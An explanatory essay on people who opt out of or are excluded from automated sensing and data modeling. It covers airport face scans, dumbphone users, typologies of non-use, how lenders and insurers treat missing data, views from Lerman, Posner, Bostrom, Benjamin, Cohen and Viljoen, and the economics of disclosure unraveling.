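# What happens to people who opt out of pervasive AI sensing and modeling

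## Who opts out, who is left out, and what a system does with a missing person

People opt out of AI sensing and modeling when they decline to let automatic systems record them, recognize them or predict what they will do. These systems include face scanners at airports, smartphones that log where their owners go, and software that lenders, insurers and public offices use to judge applicants. Most people accept these systems, but some refuse, and others are left out because they lack a phone, a bank account or identity documents. People who are left out often have the same trouble getting services as those who refuse.

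In 2023, Jeff Merkley, a US senator from Oregon, refused a face scan at Reagan National Airport in Washington. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport checkpoints, had asked him to stand for the scan, and an agent warned him that refusing would mean a significant delay. Slashdot's *You Can Say No To a TSA Face Scan*, which excerpts the Washington Post's story, reports that he showed his photo ID instead and there was no delay. Merkley also complained that on another trip that May he had seen no signs telling passengers they could decline. TSA replied, in Anchorage Daily News' *You can say no to a TSA face scan* (2023), that the airport had several. The scanner now in use compares a traveler's face with the photo on a driver's license or other ID, according to AARP. *You don't have to let TSA scan your face* (Miller, 2026) reported in late November that passengers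 can still decline, almost certainly without major repercussions.

Merkley avoided sensing, the automatic recording of people by cameras, phones and other devices, but he did not avoid identification or modeling. Identification means tying the person who is present to a name and a record, which an officer did by looking at his card. Modeling means using recorded data to predict or judge what someone is like or will do, and booking and payment records like his can be used for that whether or not a camera records the passenger. Other people avoid or object to different parts of this process. Someone who gives up a smartphone escapes most of the sensing but may still have a bank account in her own name. Another person carries a phone everywhere and objects only when a lender uses the data on it to score him.

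### From late adopters to non-users

Technology researchers long treated people who didn't use a technology as people who hadn't adopted it yet. This view comes from Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread, in which a few enthusiasts adopt first, the majority follows, and "laggards" come last.

Sally Wyatt, a sociologist of technology, noticed that the curve left out people who quit. For *They came, they surfed, they went back to the beach* (Wyatt, 2000), a draft prepared for a 1999 conference, she searched the literature for people who had quit the internet and found almost nothing. The exception was a pair of American telephone surveys by James Katz and Philip Aspden, who had included "former user" as a category only for logical completeness. In October 1995, former and current users each made up about 8 percent of respondents. Thirteen months later, 11 percent were former users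 and 19 percent were current users. When one of Wyatt's colleagues described former users to an industry adviser, the adviser thought he was "completely bonkers".

Wyatt also used herself as an example. She had passed driving tests in Canada and Britain and could afford a car, but did not own one. Surveys usually count not owning a car as a sign of deprivation. She also pointed out that not driving had hardly freed her from the effects of cars, since she still breathed their exhaust and sat in buses stuck behind them.

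From this she drew up four kinds of non-user, which she named in a later chapter. Page, Wisniewski and colleagues, in *Social media's have-nots* (2018), lay them out along two questions: did the person ever use the technology, and is staying away the person's own choice? With a smartphone as the example, the answers look like this:

| | Never used it | Used it and stopped |
|---|---|---|
| By choice | Resister: never wanted a smartphone | Rejecter: had one and gave it up |
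| Not by choice | Excluded: could never afford one | Expelled: had one until it was stolen, or until the money ran out |

*Beyond The User*, a 2009 paper by Christine Satchell and Paul Dourish, widened the list to six forms of non-use, only one of which is lagging adoption. Active resistance is a deliberate effort to avoid a technology, whether over privacy, politics or control of one's time. Disenchantment is grudging or partial use, with some nostalgia for how things were done before. Disenfranchisement covers people shut out by lack of money, disability, geography or missing infrastructure. In displacement, people benefit from a technology through somebody else, as when the owner of a village's only telephone passes on messages. Disinterest means the technology is irrelevant to the person's life.

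Satchell and Dourish objected to the late-adopter view partly because it hides the other five forms of non-use and partly because it gives researchers the wrong job. If non-use is a phase, researchers only have to work out how to end it. Satchell and Dourish cite Philip Agre's analysis of a paper about a system for tracking people around a workplace. The paper discussed privacy, but as a threat to the project's success, so the problem became how to turn "truculent refuseniks" into willing participants. Satchell had met a milder case in a study of public screens for an inner-city development, where some residents wanted to go unnoticed by both their neighbors and the technology. Ideally, for them, the display would shut down as they walked past. Satchell and Dourish say their examples are illustrations, not systematic data, and the six forms are best read as a checklist of what a survey could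 miss.

The late-adopter story fits the totals rather well. The UK Parliament's research office, POST, reports in *Digital disengagement and impacts on exclusion* (2024) that only 6 percent of UK households, 1.7 million, had no internet at home. Wyatt had acknowledged that the dropouts might all come back. But the adoption curve cannot explain why the remaining people stay offline, and it explains even less about people who use a system against their will. Baumer, Ames and colleagues, in *Why study technology non-use?* (2015), discuss the "lagging resister", who wants to stop using something but does not.

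The Markup's *Can I opt out of facial scans at the airport* (2020) describes a researcher named Mathur, who studied the social effects of machine learning and did not want his face in a database. Delta's gate staff told him he could not board without a scan. He argued for about 15 minutes while the other passengers boarded, then turned to the camera. Any count of refusals based on who got scanned would record him as willing.

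### Who refuses, and why

Nobody has a good count of the people who refuse. People who don't use something leave little to observe, which *Non-user* (Sweidan and Ejercito, 2022) treats as the central problem. People also can only refuse what they know is optional. In a survey of travelers by the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, 56 percent reported seeing no notice that they could decline TSA's scan. So the evidence on who refuses comes mostly from small interview studies, which are good for finding motives but can't show how common each one is.

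The most detailed study, *Swapping 5G for 3G* (Rothschild and Lindqvist, 2024), draws on interviews with thirteen users and two makers of "dumbphones", which include both the basic mobile phones that came before smartphones and newer phones that are deliberately limited. All the users could easily have had a smartphone and lived among people who took one for granted. Surveillance was one of their reasons for using a dumbphone, but several others had nothing to do with data. Some wanted fewer distractions. Parents wanted to keep their children off social media, or to keep a phone from interrupting time with them. Haredi Jewish users saw the phone's plainness and clumsiness as religious virtues. Rothschild and Lindqvist found that the users wanted access to the digital world on terms they had picked themselves, and few of them sound like dissidents.

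Aalto University's *Why won't some people use a smartphone?*, a summary of the same study, lists the problems non-users had with purchases, with logins that need a second confirmation by phone, and with employers who expected to reach them at any hour. During the pandemic, some could not enter places that required a mobile device. Being without a smartphone late at night could be unsafe where rides could be ordered only through an app. Non-users coped by buying separate gadgets for single functions or by borrowing a relative's smartphone. In Satchell and Dourish's terms, borrowing moves them from resistance into displacement, and it means that some of their errands are recorded on another person's phone.

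Coping like this takes money, skill or helpful relatives. The newer limited phones that Rothschild and Lindqvist looked at cost 300 to 370 euros, while an entry-level Nokia sold for about nine euros. Andrés Lucero, a design researcher, lived without any mobile phone from 2002 to 2008 and again from 2014 to 2017, at first to reduce stress. In *Living Without a Mobile Phone* (2018), he also tries to explain the circumstances that let him make that choice. Interview studies of people who refuse comfortably probably miss those who would like to refuse but lack the money, skill or help.

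Some people decide to refuse a technology only after they have lost it. In *The (other) two percent also matter*, Rosenberg and Vogelman-Natan (2021) interviewed 25 people who owned no mobile phone and found two groups. "Ideologists" had a reasoned objection to the device. "Realizers" had lost theirs, often because it broke or was stolen, then discovered that they liked life without it and never replaced it. Both groups faced stigma. In Wyatt's grid, a realizer is first expelled and later a rejecter, but a phone company would see the same cancelled number throughout.

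### Refusers and data-poor people

Whether a person chose to stay out is a separate question from how much data the systems hold about them. A refuser is someone who could take part in a data-collecting system and chooses not to. A data-poor person is someone about whom the systems hold little or no data, whether or not by choice.

Many people who opt out are not data-poor. Senator Merkley declined a scan, but photographs of his face are easy to find. Page and colleagues interviewed 17 people who called themselves social media non-users and were surprised to find that many used it for work. These people meant only that they did not socialize there. Many people are also data-poor without having refused anything. Some of the interviewees wanted the company that social media offers but felt kept out by emotional and social barriers, which a cheaper phone would not remove.

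Among older people, it can be hard to tell choice from exclusion. Birmingham City Council's *Director of Public Health Annual Report 2022 to 2023* includes case studies of residents who preferred to go to the bank, the doctor or the library in person, partly because the trip got them out of the house and among people. They also depended on others to download apps, explain them and fix problems. If such a resident's bank moved its services into an app she disliked and could not use, she would not be a refuser by the definition above, because she could not take part. But lessons would probably not get her to use the app, because she would rather talk to the cashier.

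Asking people why they are offline does not settle whether they opted out or were left out. *(Re)Examining the Non-Use of ICT* (Kellner, Massou and Morelli, 2010) reports a 2009 American survey in which 21 percent of 2,253 respondents did not use the internet. Half of these non-users gave lack of interest as the main reason, but 48 percent lived on less than $20,000 a year and 77 percent had no education beyond high school. Lack of interest may be a real preference, but people may also give that answer when the internet is out of reach or when failing at it in front of others would be humiliating. The sociologist Fabien Granjon suggests that avoiding such humiliation is a motive for some non-use.

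Sometimes other people label someone a "non-user". In *When technology non-use troubles good ageing*, Greubel, López Gómez and colleagues (2025) studied a digital service meant to relieve loneliness in old age. They found that calling an older person a "non-user" could conflict with that person's own view.

A person can be expelled from one technology and resist another. *Transient Non-Use* (Leuenberger, Rajendran and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 32 migrants in El Paso in early 2025. One of them had no phone because somebody had stolen it about a month before. The same person had earlier crossed the US-Mexico border without CBP One, the US border agency's app for arranging a legal entry, and was glad not to have used it, "because it would put me in more systems". Other migrants had also crossed undetected, but because they had run out of money and support in Mexico. The agency's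 files would show the same absence for all of them.

The difference between refusing and being shut out matters most when someone tries to help. POST reports academics' view that free devices and cheap tariffs do not bring people online if they lack the motivation. A staffed counter, however, serves people who object to an app and people who cannot use it equally well. Evidence about how shut-out people are treated when they seek a service therefore also applies to refusers, but evidence about what would get people to join applies much less.

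### Three ways to treat missing data

A system that lacks a person's data can turn the person away, fill the gap with data about other people, or treat the gap as evidence about the person.

Suppose a lender asks every applicant to link a bank account, so that software can read a year of transactions, and one applicant leaves that step blank. (The figures that follow are invented.)

If she cannot submit the form without a linked account, the lender turns her away. Nobody estimates her risk, and she goes without the loan even if she would have repaid it. Delta's gate staff treated Mathur the same way. When a person is entitled to the service, as with a welfare benefit, denying it to them is called an exclusion error.

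The lender could instead estimate her risk from similar applicants who linked their accounts. Its software finds them using the details she did supply, such as her age, job, income and address. Five in 100 of them defaulted, so it gives her a risk of 5 percent. If the lender accepts anyone below 8 percent, she gets the loan based on how other people repaid theirs.

The lender could instead look at similar applicants who left the step blank, 12 in 100 of whom defaulted. It would then treat her as a 12 percent risk and refuse her, though nothing about her has changed.

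Let X stand for the facts she supplied. A lender who fills the gap uses P(default | X, linked), while one who treats the gap as evidence uses P(default | X, not linked). The two probabilities are equal only if, among applicants with the same X, leaving the step blank is unrelated to repayment. Statisticians call data "missing at random" when a condition of this kind holds, which the first lender assumes and the second expects not to hold.

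Even when that bet is sound for the group, it can be badly wrong about her. Suppose that of every 100 people who left the step blank, 40 were hiding unpaid debts, and 10 of those 40 defaulted. The other 60 had no account to link or did not want software reading their purchases, and 2 of them defaulted, which brings the total to the 12 in 100. If she is one of the 60, her real risk is about 3 percent, but the lender treats it as 12 percent.

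The lender could also get the missing facts by having a clerk read her pay slips. This is a manual override, which lets staff serve someone who has failed or refused the digital check, as the TSA officer did by looking at Merkley's card. It helps an applicant who refuses the digital check but has pay slips, but not one who has always worked for cash and lacks records to show either the software or the clerk.

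## Four views of how people outside the data should be treated

Lawyers, economists and philosophers disagree about whether the lender who read a blank step as a sign of risk wronged the applicant. Some think the missing data causes the harm, because governments and companies plan for the people they have data on. Others think it can be fair to put people who conceal facts at a disadvantage, or that everyone would have to be recorded if the world became dangerous enough. Some defend refusal and think it should carry no disadvantage, and some doubt that one person's refusal achieves much, since other people's data can reveal what she withholds. Several of these writers don't accept everything their arguments seem to imply, and their reservations make a large difference to what would happen to someone who refuses.

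### Absence as an injury

In *Big Data and Its Exclusions*, Lerman (2013) worries about the people whom companies and governments miss when they collect data on a large scale, whereas most legal writers on the subject worry about the people whose data is collected. He compares two hypothetical Americans. One is a thirty-year-old professional in Manhattan who carries a smartphone, dates through a website, pays by card and drives through tolls with a transponder on her windshield. Even to limit the data she generates, she would have to rebuild her daily life and leave New York. The other is a man in Camden, New Jersey, who works part-time in a restaurant for cash, off the books. He has no phone, computer, car or passport. He goes online at the public library and pays cash on the bus.

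Lerman argues that collecting more data does not make up for the absence of people like the Camden man, who are missing because of poverty, geography or lifestyle. Enthusiasts for big data tolerate messy records because random mistakes tend to cancel out in a large enough collection, but these omissions are not random. If a city planned its bus routes from the movements of phones, planners could add data from another million phones and learn more about phone owners, but nothing new about the Camden man.

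Lerman expects the Camden man to lose out first as a customer. Shops may not open in a neighborhood whose residents leave little trace of what they buy, so the residents miss out on both jobs and shopping. The man may also lose out as a citizen if officials come to plan services from data that leaves him out, much as a bad census distorts election districts. When Lerman was writing, only 39 percent of the world's people used the internet, by a United Nations agency's count. He thought regional gaps in access would probably shrink.

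Lerman thinks US equality law would not help much, because courts do not treat the poor as a protected class and nobody left these people out of the data on purpose. So he proposes a new principle, "data antisubordination". At a minimum, it would guarantee that people who leave little data still get equal treatment when the state allocates public goods and services. An agency setting up a job-training program might have to consider whom its data leave out, and perhaps make up for it. He would also apply the principle, to some degree, to private companies, which hold data on a scale that governments once could not match.

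In a footnote, Lerman rejects the idea of recording everyone. He writes that a law requiring agencies and companies to collect everyone's information in the name of equality would be strange, and that collecting it in proportion to race and class would mean first finding out everyone's race and class. The Camden man can therefore keep paying cash, with a guarantee about how the state treats him. The guarantee depends on how little data a person leaves, whatever the reason. Lerman says little about people who opt out, but someone who gave up her phone on principle could claim the same protection as someone who could never afford one.

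Medical researchers come closer to wanting everyone in the data. *Health data poverty* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines the phrase in its title as people's inability to benefit from a discovery or innovation because too little data represents them. A program trained to spot skin cancer using photographs of mostly pale skin may miss cancers on dark skin. A clinic's promise to treat all patients equally would not fix that, because someone would still have to collect photographs of dark skin.

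This harm falls on a group more than on any one person missing from the data. One dark-skinned patient hardly improves the program by sharing her photographs, while a pale-skinned patient can refuse and lose almost nothing, because the developers already have plenty of photographs of people like her.

### Concealment and danger

Richard Posner, an American law professor who later became a federal judge, had much less sympathy for people who withhold facts about themselves. In his 1978 article *An Economic Theory of Privacy*, he treats secrecy as a tool and asks what people use it for, because economists would have nothing to say about privacy if it were simply a taste, like a taste for turnips.

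Withholding information is sometimes productive. A buyer would stop spending money to find out what something is really worth if he had to share the answer with the seller, so the law sensibly lets him keep quiet. But the owner of a house with a hidden defect learned of it for nothing, just by living there, so making him tell the buyer discourages no useful work.

Posner thinks that most personal facts people want to hide resemble the defect in the house. A worker who hides a serious illness from an employer, or a man who hides his sterility from his fiancée, gets an agreement that the other side might have refused or bargained over. Posner argues that people sell themselves as well as their goods, and that the law does not let a merchant describe his goods falsely. He calls such concealment "a species of fraud" (quoted in Econlib 2005) and argues that the law should not help anyone hide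 a medical history from an insurer.

For practical reasons, he opposes a general duty to disclose one's shortcomings. But he thinks other people may protect themselves by looking for those shortcomings, and the law should not stop them. He objected, for example, to the US credit law that stopped credit bureaus from reporting bankruptcies after fourteen years and most other bad news after seven. On this reasoning, the lender who is wary of a blank step is only protecting himself.

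Posner tolerates digging for information about people, but he would confine eavesdropping and other intrusive surveillance, as far as possible, to discovering illegal activity. If anyone might be listening to any conversation, he argues, people will choose their words so carefully that they communicate badly and the listeners learn little. People would also go to great trouble to avoid the listeners, which would be a loss to society. His argument would not support a company that recorded its customers' conversations all day, though it might support one that asked their acquaintances about them.

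Posner's argument is weakest on motive. He doubts that many people value reticence for its own sake, and points out that some enjoy telling their life story to a stranger on an airplane. In an undated Big Think interview, *Judge Richard Posner*, he said that "privacy basically means concealment" and that people conceal things to fool others, though he admitted that he was exaggerating somewhat and valued his own privacy as much as anyone. But the dumbphone users whom Rothschild and Lindqvist interviewed often had reasons unrelated to misleading anyone, such as religion. Posner's argument applies to them only if a lender or employer cannot tell them apart from people with something to hide.

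In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view, a person's motive for opting out hardly matters. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Making a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few people can get. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had taken only glass, metal and a battery.

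In that world, ordinary punishment would fail. Most people would never destroy a city, but a few would do it even at the cost of their own lives. Bostrom finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He hypothesizes that technology will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless states become far better at stopping individuals in advance and at cooperating with one another. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as open, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

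Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what stopping everyone in advance might take. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recording as it arrives and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask the wearer to explain or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. He estimates that monitoring the whole world would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. He chose the Orwellian name on purpose and describes the details in a note as illustrations.

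Bostrom does not say what would happen to someone who refused to wear the tag. In his sketch, the people arrested are wearers who continue a forbidden activity after repeated warnings. But a system that has to catch every attacker could hardly excuse people from the tag on request, because attackers would ask too, so sincere objectors would also have to wear it.

Bostrom is more explicit about countries. He writes that if one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a state that declined to monitor its citizens or find an equally reliable safeguard would be a "delinquent member of the international community", even if it declined out of respect for a constitutional right to privacy. He compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates. In another note he mentions a milder arrangement in which only "individuals of heightened concern" would wear tags. Most people who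 refused would then be left alone, unless refusing itself made them a concern, a possibility he does not discuss.

He argues that the danger gives a reason to strengthen surveillance, but he does not say whether that reason outweighs the others. Despots could use the system to prevent rebellion, and intolerant majorities could use it against people with unpopular beliefs or unusual lives. Even a system built in advance and kept on standby would carry a risk of what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

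*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological development is not a given. Bostrom answers the first objection by pointing out that nobody knows how destructive a black ball would be, so one attacker might be enough. He guesses that halving the number of would-be attackers would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. The second objection is stronger because he himself recommends slowing the most dangerous lines of research, and to the extent that this worked, it would weaken the case for the tags.

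### Refusal without a penalty

Doctors and researchers seek informed consent by explaining a procedure and then asking permission. In *Informed Refusal*, the sociologist Benjamin (2016) points out that they give this explanation in the expectation that people will agree. She wants institutions to prepare just as seriously for refusal. She uses the word "biodefectors" for people who resist being drawn into biological research, testing and treatment, and she studies the stigma and penalties they may face.

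Her clearest case of a penalty comes from the UK Border Agency. In 2009 the agency began a pilot project that used DNA and chemical traces of diet in hair and nails to check where asylum seekers came from. It mainly targeted East Africans whom caseworkers suspected of falsely claiming to be Somali. Geneticists protested that genes do not follow national borders. Officially, applicants gave their samples voluntarily, but the protocol let a caseworker count a refusal against an applicant's credibility if other compelling evidence pointed the same way and the refusal was not the main reason for rejecting the claim.

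Benjamin argues that a choice is coercive when one of the options carries an automatic penalty. "Automatic" is too strong for the protocol she quotes, which left the inference to the caseworker and worded it cautiously. Still, an applicant who risked deportation could hardly count on a caseworker's restraint. Benjamin found no asylum seeker who had spoken against the tests, only "secondhand refusals" from advocates and scientists. From this she concludes that a right to refuse is worth little to vulnerable people unless an institution supports it.

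In another of Benjamin's cases, Sethe Hart, the grandmother and caregiver of a girl with sickle cell disease, turned down every study the clinic proposed because she had watched other children become run-down and blamed the procedures. Clinic staff spoke of such families in terms of trust and compliance, but Benjamin would rather ask whether the institution has earned their trust. She thinks a refusal may reveal something about the people making the request, whereas Posner looks for what the refuser is hiding.

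She does not regard resistance as good in itself. She also notes that people can refuse only what someone has offered them, so those who refuse differ from those whom medicine has neglected. Lerman's Camden man mostly belongs with the neglected, so a right to refuse would do little for him.

In *What Privacy Is For*, a 2013 law review article, the legal scholar Cohen argues that people are never finished. They form themselves gradually among other people, and privacy gives them "breathing room" to try things out. She disputes the picture, found in much of the privacy debate, of a person as an adult with a finished character who puts up a wall around it. Like Posner, she uses the example of the stranger on the airplane, but she takes it to show that people who talk freely to a seatmate do not think they have also told their employer.

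Cohen worries most about a process she calls modulation. A company watches what people do, adjusts what it shows them, watches how they respond and adjusts again, steering them toward choices that are predictable and profitable. Most people go along willingly for the discounts and convenience, but she thinks they gradually lose the independence that citizens and inventors need.

Cohen proposes keeping gaps in the systems. Welfare offices, for instance, should not adjust disability benefits to each person's exact level of need, or monitor in real time what food people on Medicaid (US public health insurance for people on low incomes) are buying. These gaps would protect everyone, including people who have never thought of refusing. She proposes no explicit rule against penalizing people who refuse. She calls it a mistake to see privacy simply as an individual right, and expects little from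 giving consumers more notices and choices. She accepts that governments need some knowledge of their citizens, and leaves open whether national security might justify more surveillance in some cases.

In *Obfuscation* (2015), Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum recommend that people who cannot wait for better institutions add misleading or ambiguous data to what collectors gather. TrackMeNot, a browser extension that Nissenbaum helped create, sends invented queries to a search engine so that the company cannot easily tell which ones the user meant. Brunton and Nissenbaum think telling people to opt out is often unrealistic, because opting out can mean giving up too much of ordinary life. They present obfuscation as a weapon for people who know little about how companies use their data and have no power to change the terms.

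Obfuscation also avoids the penalty for silence, since the lender sees a full record. But it is much closer to what Posner complained of. Brunton and Nissenbaum take seriously the charges that obfuscators are dishonest, waste resources, and free-ride on people who supply honest data. Whether they defend a particular use depends on what the obfuscator is trying to achieve, how much power the other side has, and whether bystanders end up worse off.

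### Why one person's refusal may not matter

The lender who filled the gap with other people's data could judge the applicant without seeing her transactions. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014), call this the "tyranny of the minority". When a few people volunteer a fact about themselves, analysts can find which easily observed traits go with it and infer the same fact about everyone else who has those traits. In Barocas and Nissenbaum's example, some customers of the retailer Target had shared their due dates by signing up for a baby-shower registry. Analysts looked for purchases that set those customers apart, then searched for the same pattern among shoppers who had not shared a due date.

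A shopper could not have kept her pregnancy private by staying off the registry. She would have had to change how she shopped, without knowing which purchases revealed the pregnancy. Her refusal also matters less as the volunteers become more typical of everyone else. Once a company has data from a representative minority, it gains little by persuading anyone else to agree, so it has little reason to improve its terms.

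Barocas and Nissenbaum would keep consent, but they think lawmakers have relied on it too heavily. In medicine, a patient's consent works because professional duties and rules already limit what a doctor may propose. They want society to first set similar limits on data use, based on which uses suit the purposes of a clinic, a school or a shop, and then let individuals decide about the remaining uses.

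Salomé Viljoen, a legal scholar, builds a general theory on a similar observation in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). She separates the "vertical" relation between a person and the company that collects her data from the "horizontal" relation between that person and others who resemble her. In her example, a company collects information about a tattoo from Adam, and the authorities then use it to draw conclusions about Ben, who has the same tattoo but never dealt with the company. Paying Adam for his data, or improving how the company asks for his consent, would not help Ben.

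Viljoen thinks most proposals for reform go wrong here because they deal only with Adam and the company, whether they give people ownership of their data or strengthen their personal rights over it. She wants democratic institutions, with people in Ben's position represented, to decide which data to collect and for what purposes. These institutions might forbid some collection even if every participant had agreed to it. They might also require some collection for a public purpose, such as managing a water supply, from people who would rather stay out. A refuser would have a say in the rules but not always a right to be absent from the data.

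Nissenbaum has defended obfuscation and has also argued that withholding data may achieve little. These positions are more compatible than they seem. If a company can infer the missing information from other people's data, withholding it protects nobody, and adding misleading or ambiguous data may be worth trying instead.

### Seven questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement is about values, but a good deal of it depends on seven questions about how people and systems behave.

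1. Must staying silent count against a person? Posner's reasoning suggests that it often will, especially if people with good records come forward and everyone else's silence then looks worse, a process called unraveling. Benjamin wants people to be able to say no without a penalty. Both could be right, because silence can be informative about a group and still mislead about a member of it, as it did with the loan applicant.

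2. Do people and institutions really suspect those who withhold data? Posner thinks that the motive for hiding discreditable facts is often to mislead, and Benjamin shows officials writing suspicion into their instructions. Neither of them measures how common such suspicion is, or how often it is correct.

3. Which services do people lose when they refuse or fail a digital check? Lerman fears that planners will overlook the Camden man, while Benjamin is concerned with people who face a demand and a penalty. The same city could do both kinds of harm. It could put too few clinics in Camden and also turn away a patient who will not use the clinic's app. A manual override would help only the patient.

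4. How do models judge people they have little data about? Such people have thin files, meaning records with too few entries for a precise judgment. Lerman expects systems designed around the Manhattan professional to serve the Camden man badly. Barocas and Nissenbaum expect analysts to fill the gaps from other people's data. Both could be right here too. A Manhattan professional who gives up her phone still resembles thousands of recorded neighbors, but he resembles few people in the data.

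5. Does opting out keep a person from being known? Barocas and Nissenbaum doubt it, and other researchers have built formal models of how much a person's contacts reveal. Cohen's program depends on gaps that companies and agencies cannot simply fill by inference. The answer may differ from fact to fact. A retailer might infer a pregnancy from shopping habits and still have no idea what the shopper said about it at dinner.

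6. Do people who opt out protect others or harm them? Viljoen's example suggests that Adam would have protected Ben by keeping his tattoo to himself. On the account of health data poverty, patients from a poorly recorded group make each other's care worse when many of them withhold their data. These claims are compatible, since the effect depends on what the collector does with the data. Photographs of dark skin could improve a cancer test or help the police identify a protester.

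7. Can law make refusal affordable? Lerman wants a statute and Benjamin wants institutions that back the refuser, while Viljoen thinks that individual rights leave out people like Ben. A legislature could act on all three concerns, by guaranteeing service without a digital check and also limiting what companies may infer about people who never agreed. Posner would object if such a law kept lenders from learning what they needed to know, and lawmakers might strike a compromise with him over which facts those were. A compromise with Bostrom would be harder. If his hypothesis were true and a black ball had arrived, even a few unmonitored people could be too many.

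## Whether staying silent must count against a person

Economists have argued that a right to keep quiet can be nearly worthless even if nobody forces anyone to speak. Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, explains the argument with an example from the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart. A seller knows how many oranges are in a crate, while the buyer knows only that it holds at most a hundred. If the crate were opened before the sale, the oranges would rot on the way. The seller may keep quiet about the number but faces stiff penalties for lying, and the buyer can count the oranges on delivery.

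A seller with a hundred oranges will say so, because a buyer who hears nothing will assume she has fewer and pay less. A seller with 99 would then have the most of any silent seller, but the buyer would treat her like those with fewer, so she speaks up too. The same reasoning applies to 98, 97 and so on, until only a seller with one orange has nothing to gain by speaking. This is called unraveling, and Grossman and another economist, Paul Milgrom, independently worked out its general theory in papers published in 1981.

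Peppet, a law professor, thought unraveling would soon reach personal data. He described a driver, Tom Goodwin, whose insurer tracked him with a monitor in his car and cut his premiums by up to 25 percent for careful driving. Peppet asked how long it would be before refusing the monitor amounted to admitting to bad driving. He also imagined people carrying a "personal prospectus", a digital file of their bank, medical, court and job records, each linked to the institution that could confirm it. Privacy scholars had mostly tried to give people more control over such records. Peppet objected that control offers little protection here, because a bank or an employer can ask the person to hand the records over.

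One of his students faced this problem in job interviews. Another woman was telling every employer that she did not want children in the next five years. The student felt pressure to say something similar, in case employers took her silence to mean that she did want children.

### When unraveling stalls

Unraveling happens only if disclosure is cheap and the buyer can verify the facts. The buyer must also know that the seller has the information, and assume the worst when the seller stays silent. In many markets at least one of these conditions fails. Sellers on eBay Motors post photographs of a car's exterior, which cost little and which the buyer can check later, but they disclose less when disclosure costs more. Restaurants rarely published their health reports until the law required it, apparently because diners did not realize the reports existed. A seller who does not know how many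 oranges are in the crate cannot prove her ignorance, so the buyer cannot tell her from a seller who is hiding a low number.

Unraveling sometimes stops partway. Before the US required nutrition labels, low-fat salad dressings carried them and fattier ones did not. Alan Mathios, who studied the labels, suggested that fat has no natural upper limit, so shoppers could not work out how bad an unlabeled dressing might be. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes the same pattern in voluntary nutrition labeling more generally. Social norms can also stop unraveling. Without them, in an example of Posner's that Peppet repeats, beautiful people would gain by wearing as little as possible, and everyone else would have to undress or seem ugly.

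Peppet expected these limits to slow the loss of privacy without stopping it. Monitors were getting cheaper, and insurers know that their customers know how they drive. Insurers are also much better than shoppers at drawing conclusions from missing information.

Later theorists found other conditions under which people can stay silent. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) shows that unraveling depends on whether the other side can make fine adjustments to its response. Suppose a landlord accepts anyone whose chance of missing the rent seems to be under 10 percent, and silent applicants average 6 percent. She accepts them all, so the most reliable tenants gain nothing by opening their bank records. But if she has twenty applicants for one apartment, she has to rank them, and showing a slightly better record may win someone the apartment.

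The person must also gain something by disclosing. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) considers an insurer with no competitors. If a customer told it everything, the insurer would know exactly how much it could charge and would offer her a contract she was barely willing to sign. She might still disclose for fear of seeming a bad risk, but the theory no longer guarantees that everyone will.

### Ten drivers and a tracking device

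The size of the cost also matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten drivers cost their insurer $100, $200, $300 and so on up to $1,000 a year. The insurer cannot tell them apart, so it charges each driver the average, $550. It then offers a tracking device that reveals exactly what a driver costs. Drivers who accept it pay their own cost, and those who stay silent pay the average cost of all the silent drivers.

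If tracking is free and painless, the five drivers who cost $500 or less accept it first, since each was paying more than they cost. The other five cost $800 on average, so the price for untracked drivers rises to $800. The $600 and $700 drivers then accept, which raises the price to $900, and so the $800 driver accepts too. The $900 driver accepts next to avoid paying $950. Only the $1,000 driver is left, who pays $1,000 with or without the device.

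Suppose each driver dislikes being tracked as much as losing $200 a year. A driver accepts tracking only if her own cost plus $200 is less than the price charged to drivers who stay silent.

| Drivers still silent | Each silent driver pays | Who gains by accepting |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | $550 | The $100, $200 and $300 drivers |
| $400 to $1,000 | $700 | The $400 driver |
| $500 to $1,000 | $750 | The $500 driver |
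| $600 to $1,000 | $800 | Nobody |

The process stops when the five most expensive drivers are left silent, paying $800 each. The $600 driver could accept the device and pay $600, but to her that is no better than paying $800, so she stays silent. She now pays $200 more than she costs the insurer and $250 more than she paid before the device existed.

Some drivers who accept the device are worse off than before it was introduced. The $400 driver used to pay $550 and now pays $400, but she dislikes the device as much as losing $200, so she is $50 worse off. By the same calculation, the $500 driver is $150 worse off. Both accepted only because staying silent had become more expensive. Of the ten drivers, three gain from the device's introduction and seven lose, while the insurer still breaks even.

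*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) gives the general rule that a cost of disclosure prevents full unraveling only if, for some people, it outweighs the benefit of not being taken for the worst. The $900 driver is one of these people, because tracking would leave her with the equivalent of a $1,100 bill, while she would pay $1,000 if the insurer assumed the worst about her.

### What happened at a real insurer

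Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a tracking program at a major US car insurer, using data on more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. New customers could plug in a small device that recorded their mileage, speed, night driving and hard braking for up to six months. Those who did got a discount for signing up, 4.6 percent on average, and their price changed again at renewal depending on how they had driven.

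Drivers were about 30 percent safer while tracked, judged by their insurance claims. Jin and Vasserman found this by comparing the same drivers' claims during and after tracking, using untracked drivers to account for any general trend. Better driving under observation explained 64 percent of the gap between tracked and untracked drivers. The rest arose because safer drivers were more likely to sign up, as the theory predicts.

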